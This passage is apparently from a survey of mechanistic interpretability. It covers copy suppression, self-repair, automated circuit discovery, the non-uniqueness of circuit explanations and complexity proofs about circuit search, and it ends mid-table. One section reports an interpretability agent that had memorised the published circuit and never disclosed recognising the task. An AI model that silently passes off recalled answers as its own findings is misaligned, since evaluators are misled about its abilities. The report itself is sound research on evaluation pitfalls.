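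Much of the evidence comes from the parameters of head 10.7. The QK matrix determines where the head attends. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it matched a prediction of a token most strongly with that same token in the text. The OV matrix determines what the head writes. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

The researchers also removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect, measured by how much the model's output probabilities changed. They call this the most comprehensive account of any language model component to date. The work took five researchers and covers one of the model's 144 heads. It doesn't precisely predict when the head will act or how strongly.

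Copy suppression fits fairly well with the original guess that the negative heads help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, and that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence the most. They say they don't know why training produces such heads.

### Self-repair and dropout

Copy suppression also explains some of the backup behaviour seen when researchers ablate the name movers. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 have nothing to suppress, so their harmful effect disappears. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to these two heads.

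The backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers are removed than when the name movers are already copying it. The cause is still partly unknown. Removing only the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", barely affected most of the backup heads.

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it also occurs when models predict words other than names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on text like the models' training data. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

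Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that when one was removed, later parts of the model compensated for the loss. This compensation was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

Layer normalisation causes some of this self-repair. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head directly contributes 0.5, and ablation increases the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other part of the model has reacted. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, but warn that the figure is rough. Small groups of neurons in the MLP layers also contribute, but the groups differ from one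 prompt to the next.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, causes self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout, because it also occurred in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without it. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, partly compensating for the ablated layer, while MLP layers that had been pushing against the answer pushed less.

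McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but it was weaker there than in GPT-2. Dropout could make it stronger, but the Pythia models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways. A fair test would compare two models that are identical except for dropout.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation, that each layer may improve a draft answer held in the stream. Several heads could then move a name, but once one had done so, the others would normally have nothing to add. In support, they found that the "backup" heads also move names in ordinary text, with no ablation. These heads also began to move names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, "backup" describes the heads' role in one task rather than the heads themselves.

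Self-repair makes ablation a poor measure of how much a head matters, but ablation may still work for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that the search only has to sort heads into important and unimportant. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so most of those few would still stand out if self-repair hid part of their effect. The search is most likely to misclassify heads near the borderline.

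### Searching for circuits automatically

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues built to automate the patching is called ACDC. A person supplies the sentences, an altered version of each, a measure of how much the output has changed, and a threshold. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Begin with every connection between the model's heads, MLP layers, input and output.
2. Starting at the output, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with what it carried on the altered sentence.
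3. If the output changes by less than the threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for the other incoming connections, then move back to the next earlier part, and continue until only the input is left.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each deletion stays in place for all later tests, so the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections.

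ACDC must run the model at least once for every connection. Edge attribution patching avoids this by applying the slope estimate from attribution patching to connections. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sender's output between the two sentences by the slope of the final measure at the receiver's input. It then keeps the connections with the largest results.

This is much faster but has the usual errors of a linear estimate. A slower variant reduces these errors by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs.

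Miller and colleagues warn that grading these methods by how much of the hand-made circuit they recover can mislead. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages at particular positions, and kept the MLP layers running. ACDC replaces single connections with activations from altered sentences, at every position, and includes the MLP layers. If the two circuits differ, the algorithm may have failed, the people may have missed something, or the two tests may define different tasks.

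Tests on compiled transformers show how much the choice of ablation matters. Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC and two other algorithms against the connections that matter under zero ablation, and none of the three found them all. But the algorithms search by swapping in activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two algorithms to work on connections, then graded all three against the connections that matter under that kind of ablation. All three got perfect scores.

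A more realistic comparison uses InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested edge attribution patching on 17 of these, including one that does the name task. It got an average of 3.6 connections wrong per network, and the slower variant got 3.0 wrong. About three-quarters of the errors were missed connections. Yin and colleagues also tried a statistical method that observes activations without intervening. It averaged 3.2 errors and took 16 seconds per network, compared with 34 for edge attribution patching and 49 for the variant.

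These results are encouraging for the search itself, at least in small networks with a circuit to find. But a person still has to choose the behaviour, the altered sentences, the ablation and the threshold, and each choice can change the answer. The search also produces only a diagram of connections, which might show that head 8.6 feeds head 9.9, but not that 8.6 carries the position of a repeated name.

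### AI agents that already know the answer

AI agents might take over the step from a diagram to an explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it 20 example prompts and a list of the heads in a circuit, and asked it to work out what each head does. The agent could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own prompts. It used these tools about 14 times per head on average.

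They tested the agent on six published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, and a second model, GPT-5, judged whether its explanations matched the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments. This was the first sign that the test might not be measuring skill at research.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, without giving it any data. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number, and described what each group does. It made a few mistakes, such as including heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the study, so both it and the agent had seen the answers. The agent never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original study's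 terms, so its work didn't reveal that it had seen them.

The agent did not rely only on memory. When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results, its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the signal was noise. An agent that was only reciting would have done equally well with meaningless data. But milder scrambling made little difference, which could mean either that the agent could still read the results or that it was filling the gaps from memory. Because the circuit is so well known, it is a poor test of AI research agents, and later models have probably read even more about it.

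The published answers can also be wrong. Pythia-160M has its own circuit for the name task, and earlier researchers had labelled the model's head 2.6 a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't support that label. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A judge that compares the agent's answer with the published one would give the agent a lower score for rejecting the label.

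They propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output. They used many such swaps to score how well a proposed grouping puts interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. These results independently support the human classes, though 0.21 is far from a clean division. An agent that recited the published classes from memory would also score 0.21, so researchers would need unpublished circuits to rule out recall.

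## Whether one behaviour has one correct explanation

Wang and colleagues found a set of attention heads that explains much of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". They couldn't check whether a very different set would have passed the same tests, because the model has far too many subsets of heads to try. In a small enough network, a computer can try every subset.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

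Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 18 connections. Explaining the network requires identifying which logic gates it combines and where each one is. XOR can be built in more than one way. For example, it can be "OR but not AND", or it can be "the first input without the second, or the second without the first".

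Méloux and colleagues searched in two orders, which correspond to two common ways of working on larger models. In the circuit-first search, they listed the subsets of neurons and connections, ran each subset with everything else removed, and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each neuron in the circuit. They found 85 error-free circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

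A single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation can take more than two values, while a gate is only on or off. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0 counts as on, the neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as on, it is an AND gate. The rest of the network rules out some readings. If the only other neuron in the layer is an AND gate, this one must be an OR gate, because otherwise neither gate would distinguish the inputs (1, 0) from (0, 0). But if the layer also contains a copy of this neuron, at least one of the two must be an OR gate, and the number of consistent readings rises from one to three.

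In the algorithm-first search, they took a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons whose activations could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two of the 56 possible algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings to the network, including some for each of the two. This count excludes readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

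Larger networks had many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

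They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Presumably, a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity for duplicate solutions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, and experiments on toy networks can't show which difference matters more.

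### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

The algorithm-first search needs a way to check whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*. Consider a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, which works out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause and then outputs the other name. One test of it has four steps:

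1. Run the algorithm on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name came second, so the output is "Mary".
2. Replace the intermediate value "second" with "first", the value from a sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a book to". The algorithm now outputs the second name, "John".
3. Make the same swap in the network, by replacing the activations that supposedly hold this value with those from the sentence about Alice and Bob.
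4. Check whether the network's answer is now "John" too.

The score is the percentage of swaps, over many pairs of sentences, after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This is more demanding than checking that a circuit reproduces the model's normal output, because the algorithm must also predict the model's output after an intervention. But in the XOR network, two different algorithms both scored 100%. Even with a perfect score, it may be unclear where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

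In a language model, the value may not belong to particular neurons at all. Researchers therefore transform the activations first, swap some of the transformed numbers, and transform the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries taken from φ(h_source))

Here h is the list of activations on the first sentence, h_source is the list on the second, and φ is a reversible function called the alignment map. In *distributed alignment search*, a program uses examples to adjust the map until the swaps have the effect they would have in the algorithm. The map is normally linear, in effect a rotation, so the value corresponds to one or more directions in the space of activations.

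### A mapping that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network that does a task and any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
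- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the algorithm.
- The network does the task correctly.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A flexible enough φ can therefore act as a lookup table that converts each set of activations into the algorithm's intermediate values for that input. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

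The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

They also trained such mappings, using a reversible neural network as φ. They tested an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, much like the one above, on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The mappings scored close to 100% even on models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

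But the theorem proves only that a mapping exists, and training may not find it. In an experiment on small networks that compare pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50%, probably because the mappings weren't powerful enough. The mappings for the Mary-and-John task also failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data, so testing on new names would have revealed the false match.

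The other obvious remedy is to restrict φ to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose at about the same time as the model learned the task, whereas the score with the most flexible map was near 100% throughout training. This makes the linear result look more meaningful. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

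A restriction to linear maps is reasonable only if models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction by stating that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Searching only with linear maps can't resolve this disagreement, because it would miss any variable stored nonlinearly.

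### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even linear maps can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden numbers and simply outputs its input:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

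Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, copying its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, to change h₂, which is normally constant. Because patching h₃ would have given the same output, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the halfway direction normally carries the signal.

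Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the Mary-and-John task. They chose the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name, then patched it between sentences with the two names in opposite orders.

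| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that can't influence later layers. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion but accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because it fits what Wang and colleagues had found about the S-inhibition heads.

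Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the test to h₃ in the small network, a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Without its ineffective part, the patch changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail too. A genuine direction can have an ineffective part because the activations that real inputs produce may not line up with the directions that affect later layers.

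They also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. The fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, the logit difference falls by about 50% if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so a part matters if changing it consistently removes half of the preference for the right name, even if that change alone rarely alters the answer.

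Wu and colleagues then repeated the search and found one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that gave the predicted answer on about 70% of swaps, compared with 4% for the MLP layer. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored less than 20%, which suggests that the signal is spread over more of the layer.

The two groups therefore agree on where the signal is, and disagree mainly about whether the MLP result should be called an illusion. A researcher who patched only that direction and looked only at the logit difference could still have credited the MLP layer with a role it doesn't have, a mistake that patching the whole layer as well would have revealed.

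### Rival circuits in GPT-2

The networks that Méloux and colleagues searched were tiny. In 2026, several researchers looked for competing explanations in real language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided GPT-2 into about 32,500 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. A program learned which connections to keep for the Mary-and-John task, with all the others set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for using the same connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, and both ranked the right name first every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit.

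When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained, so neither circuit is simply a backup for the other. Either the 96 connections they share matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the two run together.

In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits together contained 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The result was similar without the penalty, where 20 random starting points gave circuits that shared 20 of 6,560 connections. The 11 connections shared in the first set of searches could do the task by themselves with more than 90% accuracy, so the small overlap may be weaker evidence against a single circuit than it looks.

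Chen and colleagues reduced these to just three connections, which still gave 86.7%. They lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the correct answer, "Mary". The three connections probably work because the head's query and key inputs are set to zero, so it attends to all positions equally. It lowers the score of every word it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so the score of "John" falls more than that of "Mary". If so, the three connections solve the task by counting names.

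Chen and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are active while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But an isolated circuit's accuracy shows only that it can do the task when the other connections carry zeros. The three-connection circuit suggests that what a circuit does in isolation can be quite different from what the model ordinarily does.

They also argue that no component is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they could find good circuits for each order of the two names separately. Standard searches would not reveal such a split. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language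 Models* (2026) points out, they assume one mechanism per task and can return only one circuit.

Other search methods were also unstable. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them. With another method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but by 6.4% when they had to match only its choice of name. As with the networks that learned several logic gates, there seem to be fewer possible explanations when each must account for more of the model's behaviour.

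Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour. If each connection adds something to the final scores, a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its connections' contributions. There are so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones must have almost the same sum. The right name usually leads by a clear margin, so small differences between the sums don't change the answer. The argument depends on effects being nearly additive, which is often untrue of large changes to a transformer.

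### Rival groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a smaller target that allowed an exhaustive search. Each question needed two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the final one on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

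Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the group. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Such alternatives were more common when the model favoured the right answer less strongly. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. Activations from unrelated questions also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. Even if changing some neurons can change an answer, the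 model may not normally use those neurons to produce it.

### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can have different connections and still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task stayed the same, but the tokens ranged from rare to common.

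The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also worked. The researchers conclude that the search had sampled different circuits from an interchangeable set.

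To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation had confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences at particular token positions or inside an attention head.

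This result conflicts less with the rival circuits in GPT-2 than it seems to, because both studies found a small shared core that does most of the task. The studies also had different aims, since Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differed as much as possible, while the copying study varied only the tokens. Copying is also a simpler task, so it may be more likely to have a single mechanism.

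Overlap can also depend on how it is measured. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of a transformer to predict steps in short formal proofs, then compared their circuits. Overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

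High overlap doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. A head may appear in two circuits because almost every task depends on it.

Separately trained networks can also differ in how many components it takes to change their answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. All 30 did their task with 100% accuracy. In each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of components where copying in the activations from another input would change the answer to the one for that input more than 90% of the time. The set had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen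 and four in one.

### Testing explanations against rivals

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so either can be used to calculate an orbit. The comparison is imperfect because two circuits that both give "Mary" on ordinary sentences may give different outputs when a researcher ablates a head or repeats a name.

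Whether a behaviour has one correct explanation matters more for some purposes than others. To change a model's answer, a researcher needs only one intervention that works reliably on new inputs. Showing that a model does not use a dangerous procedure is harder, because finding a harmless circuit that reproduces the behaviour doesn't rule out a harmful one alongside it.

It is easy to find a unique explanation if it doesn't have to be simple, since a network is always a correct description of itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about circuits and adds that such an interpretation is not very useful. Some of the apparent conflict between circuits may arise because researchers look for the smallest set of parts that works, while the model uses more, as in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two parallel circuits.

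*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper describes a similar result in BERT, an older language model, with random parameters. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this to some extent, although the model had learned nothing. Researchers have also obtained plausible results on random networks with sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and alignment maps.

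Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations in BERT, but it doesn't help when many explanations really do fit. The paper distinguishes two reasons why this can happen. With probes and similar methods, there may be too little data to choose between explanations, and the remedy is to allow only simpler ones. With ablation and patching, the network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, which calls for testing more kinds of intervention.

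On this view, a researcher should first state which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For a circuit, the questions might be what the model outputs after each ablation on a list. The best explanation is then a matter of fact, though several may tie. In that case, the researcher should report all of them, or at least how much the result varies between repeated searches.

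The researcher should also run the same method on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random parameters. If the real model scores higher than each of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained would have failed this test, because they scored near 100% on untrained models too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly tests the mapping and the proposed explanation together, as parts of one claim.

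These practices take little effort and would prevent many false discoveries, but they can't guarantee that only one explanation fits. Two equally simple explanations can be mirror images, with no reason to prefer either. A researcher can also choose questions that suit a preferred explanation, and the proposal requires only that the researcher disclose this choice. Adding questions can eliminate explanations that fit only the original questions, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations.

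## Proofs about the difficulty of a complete explanation

Méloux and colleagues could list every working circuit in a network with a handful of neurons, but the number of candidate circuits grows very quickly with the size of the network. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. Testing each subset on one sentence would take about 19 hours at a thousand ablation runs a second, and with 50 heads it would take about 36,000 years.

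A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 names, but a computer can alphabetise them with about a hundred comparisons, because it doesn't have to check most of the orders. Complexity theorists study which problems have shortcuts like this.

### Exact questions about circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, turned the search for circuits into exact mathematical questions. Their networks are stacks of MLP layers with ReLUs and an output of 0 or 1. A circuit is a subset of the neurons, together with the connections between them. Two of the questions are:

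- Given a network, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network?
- Given a network and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

Anyone who could answer the first question quickly could find the size of the smallest sufficient circuit for x by trying different values of u.

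Adolfi and colleagues proved that both questions are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. For the first question, the computer checks a proposed circuit by running it on x and comparing the outputs. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

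The proof converts a known hard problem into a question about circuits. One example of the problem is determining whether a group of 100 people includes ten who all know one another. Nobody has a quick general method for such problems. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two extra neurons. They choose the weights so that a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons exists exactly when ten such people do. The circuit consists of the neurons for those ten people, the 45 neurons for the pairs among them, and the two extra neurons. A quick way to find small circuits would therefore also find these groups of people.

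*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) sharpened these results and classified many more questions, including those below. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons give the same output on x by themselves? | NP-complete |
| Do some u or fewer neurons give the same output on every input by themselves? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder than NP |
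| Does removing some u or fewer neurons change the output on x? | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer neurons include at least one from every circuit that works on x? | NP-hard |
| Does the output on x survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | quick |
| Which neurons give the same output on x by themselves, with at least one known to be essential? | quick |

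The second question is harder than the first because even checking a proposed circuit is hard when it has to work on every input. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁶⁵ texts of 14 tokens. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference in difficulty between the two questions partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test set often fail on other inputs, as the Mary-and-John circuit did on sentences that repeat both names.

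The question about removing neurons from H resembles the completeness test for the Mary-and-John circuit. The computation needed to answer the question grows exponentially only with the size of H. A researcher who suspects that 20 neurons back one another up has about a million combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is.

Most of the other hard questions stay hard even for shallow networks, small weights and small circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10²³ possible circuits of ten neurons. Under a second widely believed conjecture, no method for finding sufficient circuits has a running time that explodes only with the size of the circuit. Such a method would take, say, 2¹⁰ × 1,000² steps in this example, or about a billion.

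### Approximate answers

Even a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one can be hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, no quick method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. For example, if a quick method never missed by more than five neurons, they could apply it to six copies of a network, joined so that the errors in the copies add up. The total error would be at most five, so at least one copy would have no error, and the method would have solved the original problem exactly.

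They also showed that no quick method can get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the smallest circuit size, and, under similar conjectures, that none can be right with high probability or on all but a few networks. These results don't rule out a method that guarantees, for example, a circuit at most twice the smallest size. The results also allow errors only in the circuit's size, and its output must match the network's exactly. Wang and colleagues used a much looser requirement, accepting a circuit that reproduced 87% of an average score. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

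One of the quick questions is which neurons form what they call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. A program could find one by putting the neurons in any order and removing the first half. If the output stays the same, it removes more, and if the output changes, it restores some. Each test halves the range, so searching 36,864 neurons, as many as GPT-2 small has, would take about 16 tests. The search ends when removing one more neuron would change the output. The remaining neurons are a sufficient circuit, and the next one on the list is essential to it, but any number of the others may be useless.

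Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, works partly because it suits this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and vary with its settings.

### From worst cases to trained networks

Assuming the conjectures hold, these proofs show that no quick method works on every network, though any particular network may still be easy to explain. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles about who knows whom, and training on text may never produce anything similar. The theorems also describe how running time grows with network size, so they don't establish how long it would take to explain a model of fixed size such as GPT-2 small.

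Such results don't always mean that a task is infeasible in practice, as training shows. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit has weights that classify a given set of examples correctly. Yet companies routinely train models with a trillion parameters, partly because they accept a small loss instead of a perfect fit and can add parameters until training goes well. Researchers can make a similar compromise when they want an approximate account of a behaviour, but not when they need to know that no harmful circuit exists.

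Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a search can also fail because its method is poor, and Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation alone can make a circuit look faithful or unfaithful. Still, nobody has identified a property of trained language models that would guarantee an easy search.

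### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested circuits in small networks with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They joined a copy of each circuit to the full network, fed both the same input, and had the verifier prove that the two outputs would differ by no more than a set amount for any input close to a given image.

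They tested this on standard image classifiers and compared the results with circuits from an ordinary search that checks only sample images. The circuits for classifying digits were made up of neurons, and the rest were made up of filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern.

| Images | Sampled: average time | Sampled: circuits that hold throughout the range | Verified: average time | Circuit size, sampled and verified |
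|---|---|---|---|---|
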